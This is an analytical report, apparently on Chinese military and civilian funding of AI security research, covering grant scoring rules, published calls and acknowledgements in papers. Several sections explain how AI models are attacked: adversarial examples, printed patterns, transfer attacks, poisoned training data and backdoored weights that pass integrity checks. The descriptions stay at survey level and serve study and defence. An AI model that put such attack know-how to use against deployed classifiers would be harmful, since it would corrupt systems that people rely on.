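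The budget headings on the joint fund's application form include design, materials, outside contractors, special equipment, tests, wages and unforeseen costs. Design covers computing and conference fees, which would be important for AI research, but not the cost of publishing a book. Management costs can take up at most 5% of the grant. The form also has a heading for profit, which would be odd in an ordinary academic grant and suggests that the fund took its accounting rules from equipment contracts.

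According to Nanchang Hangkong University, researchers with rapid support grants don't need a price audit or mid-project checks. The military examines their spending and results at the end. The guide presents this as a special feature of these grants, so ordinary pre-research projects probably face audits and checks along the way. The documents don't set out when a typical project receives its instalments, or what happens to the money if the project misses a target.

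### What the rules favour in robustness research

The common technology score sheet favours teams that promise numerical results. To get full marks for technical indicators, a proposal must include a complete set that matches the guide. For robustness, the easiest number to promise is accuracy against a list of known attacks, since the team can measure it and an assessor can repeat the test. But that number doesn't cover attacks that aren't on the list. Reviewers can use the 10 points for results and testing to reward a team that invites independent attackers to try to break its system, but the rules don't require them to.

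A target can also leave out robustness. One public item in the navy's 2017 call is for software that finds ships in satellite pictures. For sharper images, the software has to detect ships over 100 metres long with more than 95% accuracy, but only in clear pictures with few clouds and a fairly calm sea. A detector that is useless in haze could meet this target. The call came from the navy, not the EDD, but when any funder rewards a close match with its guide, bidders have little reason to spend money on robustness unless the guide requires it.

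The field fund suits a different kind of work, such as a new form of attack or a mathematical guarantee that covers more kinds of change to an image. It is much less suited to testing other people's defences, because the score sheet allows at most 14 of the 30 innovation points for routine follow-up research and at most 9 of the 20 theory points for an ordinary contribution. A plan to retest ten published defences could therefore get full marks for everything else and still score only 63 out of 90. It would pass, but it would probably lose to a proposal for a new defence. This is unfortunate because researchers have often broken each other's defences.

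Anonymous review helps newcomers, including young academics and AI companies with no history of military work. Reputation and facilities don't count in the blind review and make up only a tenth of the panel's marks. The private-firm bonus helps companies further, which makes sense because they have much of the field's talent. The price bonus is harder to defend, because thorough testing against many attacks takes a lot of computing time and a bidder looking for a 20% saving may be tempted to test less.

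### Are the 2017 rules still in force?

The title of the 2017 rules limits them to China's 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020). The EDD may have extended them or written new ones for the next two plans, but no successor is publicly known. The system continued after 2020. Nanchang Hangkong University's 2022 guide defines common technology projects in the same words as the 2017 rules, and the 2022 list of public items still sets a budget cap and the number of winners. These similarities don't show whether reviewers still use the same weights and bonuses.

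China has also changed the higher-level regulations that govern such rules. New procurement regulations took effect on 1 November 2021, but *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* (Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez) reported that very few details had emerged. Revised regulations on military equipment research followed on 1 March 2025. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) describes 49 articles that cover matters such as quality, costs, acceptance of finished work and confidentiality, tighten supervision, and set detailed rules on accountability. Any scoring rules that the EDD uses now must comply with these regulations, but Xinhua's summary doesn't mention scoring.

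In 2022, an unnamed unit in another part of the PLA (中国人民解放军某部) issued rules for choosing organisations to develop test instruments, *关于2022年度测试仪器研制项目评审工作规范*. Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology has posted a copy. Technical quality counts for 77 points out of 100, price for 13 and performance on earlier contracts for 10. The pass mark is 70, and organisations that have delivered late can lose a tie. Bidders who pass but don't win may develop the instrument at their own expense, and the military will list it in its catalogue if it passes the final inspection.

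The 2022 rules have no bonus for private firms. Without the 5-point bonus, the firm in the invented example would have lost to the university by 82 to 78. But the unit was buying finished instruments rather than funding early research, so its rules are only weak evidence that the EDD has also dropped the bonus.

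## What do the published calls ask for?

Funders fix the topics and targets in advance, so the calls are the most direct public evidence of what the military wants. The most detailed call is the 2022 list of public items for shared information systems, a 47-page file on Zhejiang Gongshang University's website. Its 66 items include an eye-tracking system for soldiers' helmets, a fast processor and a way to store data in DNA.

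None of the 66 published calls is about adversarial examples, backdoors or the verification of AI models. Six are about computer and data security, and one of these covers the data used to train models. Several others would fund AI systems and set targets for accuracy or speed, but not for resisting deception.

### Who issued the 2022 list?

The file doesn't name its issuer, and no accompanying notice is publicly known. The EDD is the most likely issuer. Under its 2017 rules, common technology projects are for work at readiness levels 4 to 6. Of the 66 items in the file, 65 are in that range, most of them at level 5, and the other, DNA storage, is at level 3. The file's title also contains 装备预研, "equipment pre-research", and 共用, the word for "common" or "shared" in the Chinese name of the common technology line.

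The EDD is probably the issuer. Fifty-two of the items are for components, chips, sensors and measuring instruments, which every service needs, and the EDD develops equipment for all the armed forces. That makes it a more natural sponsor for these items than the navy or the army. The title isn't an exact match, since it refers to shared information systems, not common technology, and the navy's 2017 call shows that other parts of the PLA publish pre-research lists too. Only a notice from the issuer would confirm the EDD's role.

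### The six security items

The budget caps on the 2022 list add up to 303.2 million yuan (about $45 million at the time). The six security items account for 29.4 million yuan, just under a tenth. One project to design a 3 GHz processor has a cap of 20 million yuan.

| Topic | Cap (million yuan) | Readiness level | Months | One of the required results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure computing architecture | 4.0 | 4 | 36 | Withstand seven types of software flaw without changes to application code |
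| Processor flaw detection | 5.1 | 5 | 36 | Detect at least 85% of publicly known processor flaws |
| Software flaw verification | 5.0 | 5 | 36 | Cover at least 90% of publicly known flaws when source code is available |
| Software integrity | 6.5 | 6 | 24 | Support at least two Chinese processor architectures and two Chinese operating systems |
| Multi-party computation | 2.8 | 4 | 24 | Train a model on two parties' hidden data in under 1,000 seconds |
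| Encryption on programmable chips | 6.0 | 5 | 36 | Check a 100,000-gate encryption module for leaks within an hour |

The secure computing project is based on the assumption that programmers will never remove every flaw from their software, so the hardware should stop attackers from exploiting any that remain. The processor would limit the states a program can enter and watch for abnormal behaviour instruction by instruction. To test this, the winning team has to run deliberately flawed programs on an emulated version of the machine.

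This could protect a drone's image classifier from an intruder who breaks into the onboard computer and changes the classifier's weights. It wouldn't help against a printed pattern on a truck's roof that fools the classifier by exploiting a weakness in what the model learned. The processor still executes every instruction correctly, so there is no abnormal behaviour to detect.

The software integrity project has a similar limit. It is meant to detect tampering with operating systems and other basic software, from start-up onward. According to the list, some Chinese operating systems still depend on Microsoft's technology for secure start-up, which the military regards as a risk. The new system must protect programs, important resource files and configuration files. If engineers included a model's weights among those files, the system could detect whether someone swapped them after release.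 But if an attacker had planted a backdoor during training, the engineers would approve the corrupted weights as genuine and the system would protect them.

Two of the projects are about finding flaws. One would test processors by generating large numbers of small programs and using those that reach untested parts of the chip to guide the next batch. A single server must produce at least 10,000 valid tests an hour, and together the tests must cover at least 80% of the processor's internal design. The team also has to find at least ten previously undisclosed flaws in open-source or Chinese processors, which is an unusual thing to promise because nobody knows how many such flaws there are.

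The other project checks whether publicly reported flaws affect operating systems, databases and office software. It must collect reports from at least 50 sources and gather at least 80% of the published proofs of concept, which are short programs showing that someone can exploit a flaw. It must also adapt these programs to run on different processors. The stated aim is to find and fix flaws quickly.

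The encryption project is for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An attacker can sometimes work out a chip's secret key by measuring how much power the chip uses while encrypting. The winning team must try this attack on its own design, using machine learning as well as older statistical methods. It must also formally verify that the encryption module doesn't leak secrets. Someone searching by keyword could easily mistake this for a project on verifying AI, but the team would be verifying a circuit and using machine learning to attack it.

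Multi-party computation is the closest of the six to AI security. It allows several organisations to calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to each other. For example, three military data centres might hold the numbers 12, 30 and 8 and want to know only the total. The first splits 12 into three random-looking pieces, such as 57, −61 and 16, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two do the same with their numbers. Each centre then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 50, and no centre has seen another's number.

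Multiplication is harder because the centres must exchange extra messages, and training a model takes many multiplications. The list therefore sets a speed target of more than 10 million integer multiplications a second. Two participants must also be able to train a model with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on tables of 50,000 rows and 500 columns.

This protects the training data from theft, so it counts as AI security under the definition used here. But a participant could still poison the model by contributing false data, which the calculation would include. Hiding the data may even make poisoning harder to notice, because the other participants can't inspect what they are training on.

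### What the list requires of AI systems

The AI items show more about the funder's priorities than the security items do. One project, capped at 5 million yuan, is for software that analyzes a drone's camera feed and sends back a short text description when jamming leaves too little bandwidth for video. The software must detect targets with at least 85% accuracy within 100 milliseconds, using visible, low-light and thermal cameras, and the text must use no more than 32 kilobytes a second. This makes the system robust to a poor radio link, but a team could meet every requirement with a detector that camouflage or a printed pattern easily defeats.

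Another project, capped at 4 million yuan, explicitly aims for robustness (鲁棒性). It is for an earpiece that lets soldiers speak commands in noise of up to 120 decibels, or mouth them silently. The device combines skull vibrations with ordinary sound and lip-reading. It must recognise at least 300 silent commands with 90% accuracy and 500 spoken ones with 85%. The funder specifies the adverse conditions in detail, including the ratio of speech to noise. The list has no comparable specification for deliberate deception, such as an enemy playing a recording designed to trigger the wrong command.

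The list includes a 7-million-yuan project for an AI chip for machines that keep watch for long periods on little power, then need much more computing for a strike. To save energy, the chip would have a mode that runs a target-detection model with less precise numbers. This rounding can change the model's answers, especially in close cases. The list sets targets for the chip's speed, energy use and numerical precision, and requires it to process at least 30 images a second, but it doesn't set a target for how often the detector must be right.

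By contrast, software that inspects electronic components for cracks and other defects must be at least 99% accurate, and at least five defence-industry organisations have to try it out. That project takes place in a factory, where people are unlikely to hide defects from the software.

The EDD may fund defences against adversarial examples that don't appear on this list, which covers only public items from one year and one area of pre-research. Work on AI models may come under another heading, and some of the public items must contribute to a larger project that isn't listed. The military may also prefer not to announce which attacks it worries about, though this explanation is less convincing because the EDD openly uses the list to seek undisclosed flaws in China's own processors.

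The omission of any test against a hostile opponent is more informative in the individual AI items, because they are detailed enough to specify light levels, noise, delays and bandwidth. For these projects, at least, resistance to deception was not a published condition of success.

### Earlier topics from the field fund

The EDD's field fund advertised more than 100 topics in August 2018. The topics were labelled "general" or "key" field-fund projects, the same two grades as in the EDD's 2017 rules, so the attribution to the EDD is fairly secure. General projects had a cap of 500,000 yuan, and key projects had caps of 2–3.5 million.

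Sixteen of the topics were about perception, planning and control for intelligent and unmanned systems. None of these mentioned adversarial examples or backdoors, but several set requirements for robustness or reliable autonomy. One was for improving video taken at night or in fog and rain. The method had to raise the contrast of targets by at least 30% and roughly double the distance at which they were visible. Another was for drone formations that lose a member or a radio link. With at least 16 drones in the air, the software had to work out a new pattern of connections within half a second.

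One topic came closer to security. It required researchers to reconstruct the structure of an enemy's command network from battlefield data, some of it missing or false. The method had to be more than 90% accurate when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. An enemy could plant false data, so this is partly a defence against deception. But the only numerical condition attached to the accuracy target was the noise level, and random noise is much easier to handle than false data designed to mislead a particular method.

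The most worrying target was for software that would help autonomous platforms and fire-control systems judge threats. The software had to recognise at least five kinds of behaviour, such as firing a gun or throwing a grenade, and tell whether soldiers, civilians or rioters were responsible. It had to do this within one second, with 80% accuracy. Software that only just met this target would be wrong one time in five, even if nobody was trying to fool it. This was early research, and a deployed system would presumably have to do better. Still, a funder that accepts 80% accuracy under ordinary conditions is not yet close to asking how accurate the software would be under attack.

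### Small grants for robot swarms

Reliable autonomy is much more prominent in a 2025 call from the National Key Laboratory for Swarm Coordination and Autonomy (群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室). Nankai University has posted the guide to the laboratory's open fund, which pays outside researchers to work on nine topics. Seven are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) each and two at 250,000. The caps total 1.9 million yuan, which is less than the lowest cap for a security item in 2022.

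The guide doesn't name the body that supervises the laboratory. Its topics are plainly military, and several concern ground vehicles, but that is equally consistent with supervision by the EDD, the army, SASTIND or a state arms company. The title "national key laboratory" doesn't identify the supervisor either, since civilian ministries also support laboratories with similar titles. The guide is good evidence of what one defence-related laboratory wants, but it can't count as a CMC call.

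The topic most directly about reliable autonomy concerns groups of robots trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and receives rewards for good results. If the robots train with perfect radio links, they may learn to rely on messages that jamming would cut off in battle. Researchers must study how interference affects what the robots have learned, then develop methods that adapt to jamming, changes in bandwidth and changes in which robots can reach each other. They must deliver a simulator, algorithms and at least three reports, but they don't have to show that the methods work on real robots.

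Two other topics cover navigation when the usual methods fail. One is for driverless vehicles in snow and without satellite signals, and combines laser scanning, motion sensors and wheel measurements with knowledge of the road layout. The other is for vehicles crossing open country with little guidance, and has one of the larger caps. It includes a measure of how much the vehicle should trust each sensor. The guide presents this mainly as a response to difficult terrain and interference, but it could also help against deception. If a false satellite signal placed the vehicle in a lake while its wheel measurements and laser scanner placed it on a road, the software could give the satellite signal less weight.

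The laboratory also wants to stop enemies from stealing or altering data that robots share. The proposed system would encrypt data so that only robots with the right attributes can unlock it, and would allow calculations on data while it stays encrypted. It would also check every robot that joins, and wouldn't trust a robot just because it is already inside the network. Encryption can't stop a captured robot with valid keys from reporting a false position for the enemy, so the most useful part for AI security may be the requirement that robots compare their information to spot abnormal behaviour. The laboratory will pay at most 200,000 yuan for all of this, including a working prototype, which suggests that it expects researchers to build on work they already have.

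None of the nine topics concerns adversarial examples or poisoned training data. Four contain the ambiguous word 对抗, but only in its military senses.

The guide is also much vaguer than the 2022 list. It sets no accuracy targets, and the closest it comes to a performance figure is saying that a swarm should start up within seconds. Instead, every project must produce at least one academic paper, and two must produce at least two, so the nine grants should lead to at least 11 papers. Some of these might give more detail about the experiments than the call does.

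### How civilian calls compare

SASTIND, a civilian agency, issued a broader call in 2018, the *Guidelines for Basic Research and Cutting-Edge Technology Projects*. It has 17 key tasks and 24 smaller "incubation" areas, grouped under six themes with a section for university disciplines. Key projects receive 3–5 million yuan, incubation projects 1–3 million and discipline projects 0.5–1 million, usually over two or three years. These sums are similar to the caps on the 2022 security items.

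One of SASTIND's themes is "highly reliable information security and new types of communications", but its two key tasks are not about AI security. The first uses intelligent methods to find flaws in firmware, the software built into devices. CSET's English translation calls the second "fixed decryption" of electronic documents. The original Chinese term, 定解密, more likely refers to classifying and declassifying documents, since 定密 is the standard word for deciding that something is secret. If so, the task is to develop software that helps officials sort files, not break codes.

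The theme on detection and autonomous control includes recognising targets in complex scenes and adapting a rocket's controls during flight. Adaptive control is relevant to reliable autonomy because a rocket has to stay stable when its engines or the air around it don't behave as expected. But SASTIND published only the titles of its tasks, and private companies had to go through official channels to see the technical targets. The public guide therefore doesn't show whether any of those technical targets involved attacks on AI.

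SASTIND also told applicants to coordinate with military research programmes and avoid applying for the same work twice. This suggests that its funding is separate from the EDD's.

The most specific targets for AI security come from an entirely civilian programme. Peking University has posted a draft of *“十四五”国家重点研发计划“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南*, the 2022 call on cyberspace security under the National Key Research and Development Program. The draft's first topic is distributed learning, in which several participants train a model together. It lists data leaks, model tampering and model theft as dangers.

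Under the draft call, researchers must be able to train models with at least a million parameters on encrypted data within hours and get predictions from them within seconds. Encryption may reduce prediction accuracy by no more than 3%. When participants attack the training process, the system must detect more than 98% of the attacks and lose no more than 5% in accuracy. The military's multi-party computation item has the same goal of training on hidden data, but it sets no equivalent target for dealing with a malicious participant.

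Even the 98% target doesn't specify which attacks count, so a team could choose ones it already knows how to catch. The draft also sets no limit on false alarms, although the accuracy requirement partly makes up for this, since a system that rejected too many honest contributions would probably produce a poor model. The draft may have changed before the science ministry issued the final call. But it shows that by 2022 AI security as such was not too sensitive for a Chinese government programme to discuss attacks on AI models openly and publish numerical targets for stopping them.

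### The calls side by side

No full call from the Science and Technology Commission is publicly available. The Commission's entry in the table is based on the list of fields from Nanchang Hangkong University, so it shows only that AI was eligible.

| Call | Issuer | Year | Topics closest to AI security or reliable autonomy | Money (yuan) | Confidence in the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
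| Field fund | EDD | 2018 | Vision in bad weather, false battlefield data, drone formations that lose a link | 500,000 for a general project, 2–3.5 million for a key one | Fairly high: the topics carry the fund's name |
| Basic research and frontier technology | SASTIND (civilian) | 2018 | Firmware flaws, adaptive rocket control | 0.5–5 million per project | High: the guide names SASTIND |
| Shared information systems, public items | Probably the EDD | 2022 | Training on hidden data, software integrity, speech recognition in noise | 303.2 million in total, 29.4 million for six security items | Medium: inferred from the title and readiness levels |
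| Technical Field Fund | Science and Technology Commission | 2022 | Unknown: "AI for military use" is one of the fields | Under 1 million for a general project, 2–3 million for a key one | Medium: usual attribution, with indirect support |
| Cyberspace security (draft) | Ministry of Science and Technology (civilian) | 2022 | Model tampering, model theft, data leaks | No figure given for the topic | High for the programme, but the text is a draft |
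| Swarm laboratory open fund | The laboratory itself | 2025 | Learning under jamming, navigation without satellites, secure data sharing | 200,000–250,000 per topic, 1.9 million in total | High for the laboratory, none for a link to the CMC |

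## What do published papers reveal about the research that was funded?

Published papers show some of what researchers did with the money. A 2023 survey of defences against adversarial examples lists a grant number from the Basic Strengthening Program, so at least one CMC programme has supported people who work on AI security. But researchers with civilian grants publish very similar papers, including papers on attacks, so a paper's subject is a poor guide to who funded it.

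### Reading a grant number

A funding acknowledgement is the note, usually on the first page or just before the references, in which researchers name their funders and give the grant numbers. Funders commonly require one, and researchers also benefit from including it because papers that carry the grant number help show that the money produced something. This makes the note a little less reliable, since a team that needs results for one grant may add its number to a paper that has little to do with the project.

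A grant's number is often more useful than its name. Basic Strengthening Program grant numbers contain JCJQ, the initials of *jichu jiaqiang* (基础加强), "basic strengthening". *Effects of audiovisual interactions on working memory*, a psychology paper, lists a "Military Science and Technology Commission Basic Strengthening Plan Project" with the number 2020-JCJQ-ZD-263-04 in its funding note. The grant holders' own attribution of the programme to the commission is better evidence than the muddled entry in Nanchang Hangkong University's guide.

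*A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists number 2022-JCJQ-JJ-0287 and gives a fuller Chinese name, 国防科技基础加强技术领域基金, which identifies the programme's Technical Field Fund. JJ presumably stands for *jijin* (基金), "fund", so other numbers containing JCJQ-JJ probably come from the Technical Field Fund too.

The name a paper gives for a grant may not identify the series it belongs to. *Shared and Unshared Feature Extraction in Major Depression During Music Listening* lists a JCJQ-JJ grant only as "National Foundation in China", the same name it uses for a grant from a different series. *Alteration of N6-Methyladenosine mRNA Methylation in a Human Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocyte Model*, a study of heart damage from cancer drugs, lists another JCJQ-JJ grant as the "Basic Research Reinforcement Project".

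| Grant number | Name in the paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2020-JCJQ-ZD-263-04 | Military Science and Technology Commission Basic Strengthening Plan Project | Working memory |
| 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252 | National Foundation in China | Depression and music |
| 2021-JCJQ-JJ-1079 | Basic Research Reinforcement Project | Heart damage from drugs |
| 2022-JCJQ-JJ-0287 | Technical Field Fund of the defence Basic Strengthening programme (in Chinese) | Adversarial training |

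An exact search for "Basic Strengthening Program" would miss all three English names, whereas a search for JCJQ finds all four grants. The range of subjects suggests that either the programme pays for a lot of medicine and psychology or some authors acknowledge its grants on papers only loosely related to them. In both cases, a reader cannot tell from the grant number what topic the researchers won money to study.

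The last part of the number may be a serial number that restarts each year. If so, the fund issued at least 1,079 numbers in 2021, far more than the 403 topics in the round that Nanchang Hangkong University described. Several teams may have won funding for the same topic, or the fund may have held more than one round. The numbers may also not be sequential.

The EDD's grants are harder to identify. *A Fusion Algorithm of Object Detection and Tracking for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* acknowledges the "Equipment Pre-Research Field Fund 13th Five-Year", number 61403120109, followed by the letters BIT, probably for Beijing Institute of Technology. The name matches the EDD's field fund, but the number contains no initials that identify the programme, and one example isn't enough to work out what its digits mean.

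That paper is about unmanned boats. It combines detection, which finds objects in a single camera frame, with tracking, which follows them from one frame to the next. One author worked for China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships. The subject is close to the perception and control topics that the field fund advertised in 2018. It has some relevance to reliable autonomy, because a boat that loses sight of another vessel can't reliably avoid it. But the paper doesn't connect the EDD to research on deceiving or protecting AI models, though other papers may well do so.

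American acknowledgements can reveal much more about a project's purpose than a JCJQ number, which identifies only the programme and the year. *Compact Neural Architecture Designs by Tensor Representations* is about making neural networks smaller, and its title doesn't suggest a connection to security. But its funding note names DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme, whose name shows what the Pentagon hoped to get from the work.

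### A survey of adversarial training

Sui and colleagues' survey is the most useful of the four JCJQ papers because it is directly about AI robustness. Its grant number is from 2022, when the Technical Field Fund listed AI for military use among its fields. This makes it fairly likely that the fund had some interest in adversarial training, but it doesn't prove that the fund had advertised a topic on it.

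Adversarial training is a defence in which engineers attack their own model and then train it on the results. According to *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning*, this brings attack and defence into one framework. The standard formula is

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *y* is the correct label and *L* measures how wrong the model is. The inner step looks for the most damaging change *δ* to each picture, of at most *ε* per pixel. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The computer repeats both steps thousands of times, which makes this kind of training much slower than the ordinary kind.

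The toy truck classifier illustrates the effect of adversarial training. Each of its 10,000 weights was +0.01 or −0.01, so a change of 0.01 at every pixel shifted the lead of "truck" by 1, enough to flip the label. If adversarial training produced a classifier that ignored 9,000 of the pixels and gave the other 1,000 weights of +0.04 or −0.04, the same attack could shift the lead by at most 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.4. If "truck" led by 0.7 before the attack, it would still lead by at least 0.3 afterward.

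The new classifier starts with a smaller lead, so it may make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. It is also easier to fool with a small printed pattern. If a pattern changes 20 of the important pixels from black to white or the reverse, it can shift the lead by 20 × 0.04, or 0.8, which is enough to flip the label. The same 20 pixels could have shifted the original classifier's lead by only 0.2. Real networks don't behave this simply, but they have the same general problem that the defence is for the kind of attack the engineers used in training.

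The survey classifies methods for both steps, then covers the data sets and attacks that researchers use to test the results. Sui and colleagues call adversarial training a heuristic defence, meaning that it tends to work but isn't guaranteed to. The survey reviews existing work and presents no new system. The journal received it on 27 October 2022, in the same year as the grant, so it may be an early product of the project, written while the team was learning what others had done. Later papers from the same grant would be better evidence of the grant's purpose.

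The acknowledgement also lists two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation and one from Shandong province. Any of the four grants could have paid for most of the work.

### The same subjects with civilian money

Two years earlier, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), from Wuhan University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and Tsinghua University, published a survey of much the same field, *针对深度学习模型的对抗性攻击与防御* ("Adversarial attacks and defences for deep learning models"). Their funding came from the National Key Research and Development Program and the National Natural Science Foundation. Readers could not tell from the two titles alone which survey had a military grant.

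Research on attacks isn't necessarily funded by the military either. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make attacks transfer better between models, so that an attacker can develop one on a freely available model and use it against a model that outsiders can't inspect. The acknowledgement lists ten grant numbers from the national foundation, a university research fund and governments including those of Tibet and Guangdong. None of the programmes it names belongs to the CMC.

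Two of the ten grants come from the "GJYC program of Guangzhou" and the "ZJ program of Guangdong". Their initials are as unclear as JCJQ, but both programs are local. Unexplained letters in a Chinese acknowledgement are often just untranslated abbreviations.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) is another attack paper on the same problem. Its funders include the science ministry's key programme, cities and provinces in northern China, and an institute of advanced medicine. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), a defence paper, received national, provincial and Hong Kong funding. Researchers need attacks to test defences, and Chinese civilian funders evidently regard both as ordinary computer science, as do most of their counterparts elsewhere.

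*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) is about whether attacks developed with simulated radar pictures also work on models built for real ones. SAR, or synthetic aperture radar, makes pictures with radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud, and ATR is automatic target recognition. An attacker can simulate pictures of a tank much more easily than collect an opponent's radar data. The military use is obvious, and the bibliography includes a US Air Force database of targets, but the acknowledgement names only the national key programme, the national foundation, and talent and graduate schemes in Changsha and Hunan.

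Counting papers on military subjects would overstate how much research can be traced to the CMC. A count of JCJQ numbers would miss any CMC funding that authors didn't report, and neither count comes close to measuring how much research the two organs fund.

### A cheaper test for robustness

A military buyer would especially like a single dependable number when testing a model. In *ROBY* (2020), Chen, Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University of Technology and Zhejiang University proposed a way to estimate a model's robustness without attacking it. They acknowledge the national foundation, Zhejiang's provincial foundation, the city of Ningbo and a laboratory of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They name no CMC or EDD programme.

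A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers before it chooses a label, and pictures that it treats as similar end up close together. ROBY measures how tightly each class clusters and how far apart the clusters are. For each pair of classes, it adds the two average distances from the centre and subtracts the distance between the centres. For example, if trucks lie 1 unit from their centre on average, buses lie 2 units from theirs, and the centres are 6 units apart, the raw score is 1 + 2 − 6 = −3. If the centres were only 2 units apart, the score would be +1, and a small push could move a truck in among the buses. Lower scores are better. (The paper's equations define the spread the other way round, but its algorithm works like this.)

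Chen and colleagues tested ten well-known networks on three standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits, one of clothing, and one of animals and vehicles. They compared the scores with the success rate of a standard attack that repeatedly makes small changes to a picture, each chosen to increase the model's error the most. For the digits and clothing, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which a person would easily notice.

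ROBY ranked the ten networks in the same order as the attack did on all three collections. On the animals and vehicles, the attack succeeded 39% of the time against the most robust network, which had a ROBY score of 0.29, and 89% of the time against the least robust, which had a score of 0.44. ROBY took about a fifth of a second, compared with 16 to 31 seconds for the attack. An exact match in all 30 places is unusual, and another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

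ROBY is less convincing as a scale, because a buyer couldn't use the score to work out how often an attack would succeed. In a separate test on the digits, the researchers widened a simple network from 100 to 3,000 neurons per layer. The attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to 91%, but the score fell only from 0.550 to 0.541. Widening the network to 4,000 neurons lowered the success rate by only another 3 percentage points, but the score fell by 0.07.

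ROBY also doesn't reliably show when a network has been defended. Adversarial training, the defence tested, improved the score on unaltered pictures in 29 of 30 cases, but sometimes by almost nothing, as with one network that went from 0.4138 to 0.4133. The improvement was usually larger when Chen and colleagues calculated the score on attacked pictures, but that requires running an attack, which ROBY was supposed to avoid.

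A method like this would appeal to a bidder under the EDD's 2017 rules, which reward proposals for measurable results and low prices. It could be a sensible first check on hundreds of candidate models, but it would be a risky contract target because engineers could train a model to produce tidy clusters without making it any harder to fool.

### Joint funds and their partners

Some National Natural Science Foundation grants come from joint funds, in which a partner such as a province, a ministry or a company contributes money alongside the foundation and helps set the topics. Some of these grants have numbers beginning with U. *Encoding Propagation Invariance into Light* (2026), an optics paper, lists U24A20313 under the foundation's "Joint Funds", separately from the ordinary grants.

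Other papers don't make the distinction. The residual-perturbation paper lists U21A20470 as an ordinary foundation grant, and the Wuhan survey lists U20B2049 under the foundation's "Key Program". All three acknowledgements omit the partner, if there was one.

The partner's missing name could be important. China's nuclear-weapons designer is the partner in the foundation's NSAF fund, and a state company that makes military electronics could be the partner in another. A paper could then look entirely civilian even though a defence organisation had helped choose its topic. But the partner could just as easily be a provincial government that wants more engineers, so a U-number alone shouldn't count as evidence of a military link. A reader would need the foundation's award list or the guide for that fund and year to identify the partner.

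Sui and colleagues' Shandong grant is also from a joint fund, this time at provincial level. It doesn't identify its partner either.

### Papers from military universities

An author's employer can be a stronger sign of military interest than a grant number. *基于噪声初始化、Adam-Nesterov方法和准双曲动量方法的对抗样本生成方法* (Zou, Duan and colleagues, 2022) comes mainly from researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing and is about attacks on image classifiers that the attacker can't look inside. One co-author worked at the North China Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the state defence-electronics group CETC. This affiliation links the paper to a defence company more clearly than any of the U-numbers do.

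The researchers made alterations to pictures transfer better by changing how the search for them starts and how it uses earlier steps. Their strongest combination succeeded an average of 88.68% of the time against classic defences and 82.77% against more advanced ones, with no extra computing time. Defences that stop fewer than one attack in five would be of little use on a battlefield, but these alterations were digital, not physical.

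Researchers at the same university have also worked on defence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Defense Boundary-Based Speech Forgery Method Recognition*, try to identify which technique someone used to fake a voice, even when the forger has altered the recording to mislead the software. This could help an investigator trace forged orders or a bank trace a fraud.

Sun, Chen and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology reviewed attacks on image recognition models, and defences against them, in *深度卷积神经网络图像识别模型对抗鲁棒性技术综述* (2021). They name the military, along with medicine, security and self-driving cars, as a field where small alterations to images create serious risks for deployed models. They also work through an example of an attack on target recognition in radar images. The review covers both poisoning and adversarial examples, so by 2021 PLA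 researchers were openly discussing the two main ways to corrupt a model's answers.

The PLA runs these universities, so it supports the research at least by paying salaries and providing laboratories. The money for a particular project could still come from the army, the university, the EDD, the Science and Technology Commission or a civilian grant, which military researchers can also win.

*MFA-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most explicit weapon application, a network that helps an anti-ship missile recognise its target despite decoys and interference. Unlike the ship-finding software in the navy's 2017 call, this network is meant for difficult conditions.

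The network combines information from radar, an infrared sensor and a receiver that picks up ships' own radio and radar signals. Each source has its own branch, and a later stage learns how much weight to give different parts of the combined information. If a flare misleads the infrared sensor, for example, the other two sources may still point to the right ship. To make the network's decisions more stable, the researchers then use adversarial training with an attack that builds up momentum over repeated steps.

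MFA-Net scored higher than the models the researchers compared it with on an index that combines recognition accuracy, resistance to interference and speed. Its score of 0.8531 doesn't mean that it recognises 85% of ships, and a fast network with mediocre accuracy could in principle match a slower, more accurate one. Its performance also stayed stable when the researchers varied the strength of the interference, which is a more relevant test than accuracy on clean data. But training against small calculated changes may not make a missile robust to a new type of decoy, just as retraining did not make the truck classifier robust to a printed pattern.

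The journal's abstract page has a funding heading but lists no funder. There may have been no grant, the authors may have chosen not to name the funder, or the journal may have failed to copy the information to the web. It would be unusual for a paper about guiding missiles to have only civilian funding, but the missing entry is not evidence that the EDD or the commission paid for the work.

### Missing funders and missing results

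Researchers can leave a military funder out of an acknowledgement. China University of Mining and Technology hides the titles of its commission grants, and a university that does this may not want the grant numbers to appear in an international journal. Authors may also name a grant in the Chinese version of an acknowledgement but shorten or mistranslate it in the English one.

When a paper lists several grants, their order and number rarely show which funder paid for what. The optics paper is more helpful than most because it puts an author's initials after each grant. If Sui and colleagues had done the same, readers would at least know which of the seven authors held the JCJQ grant and could look for that person's other work.

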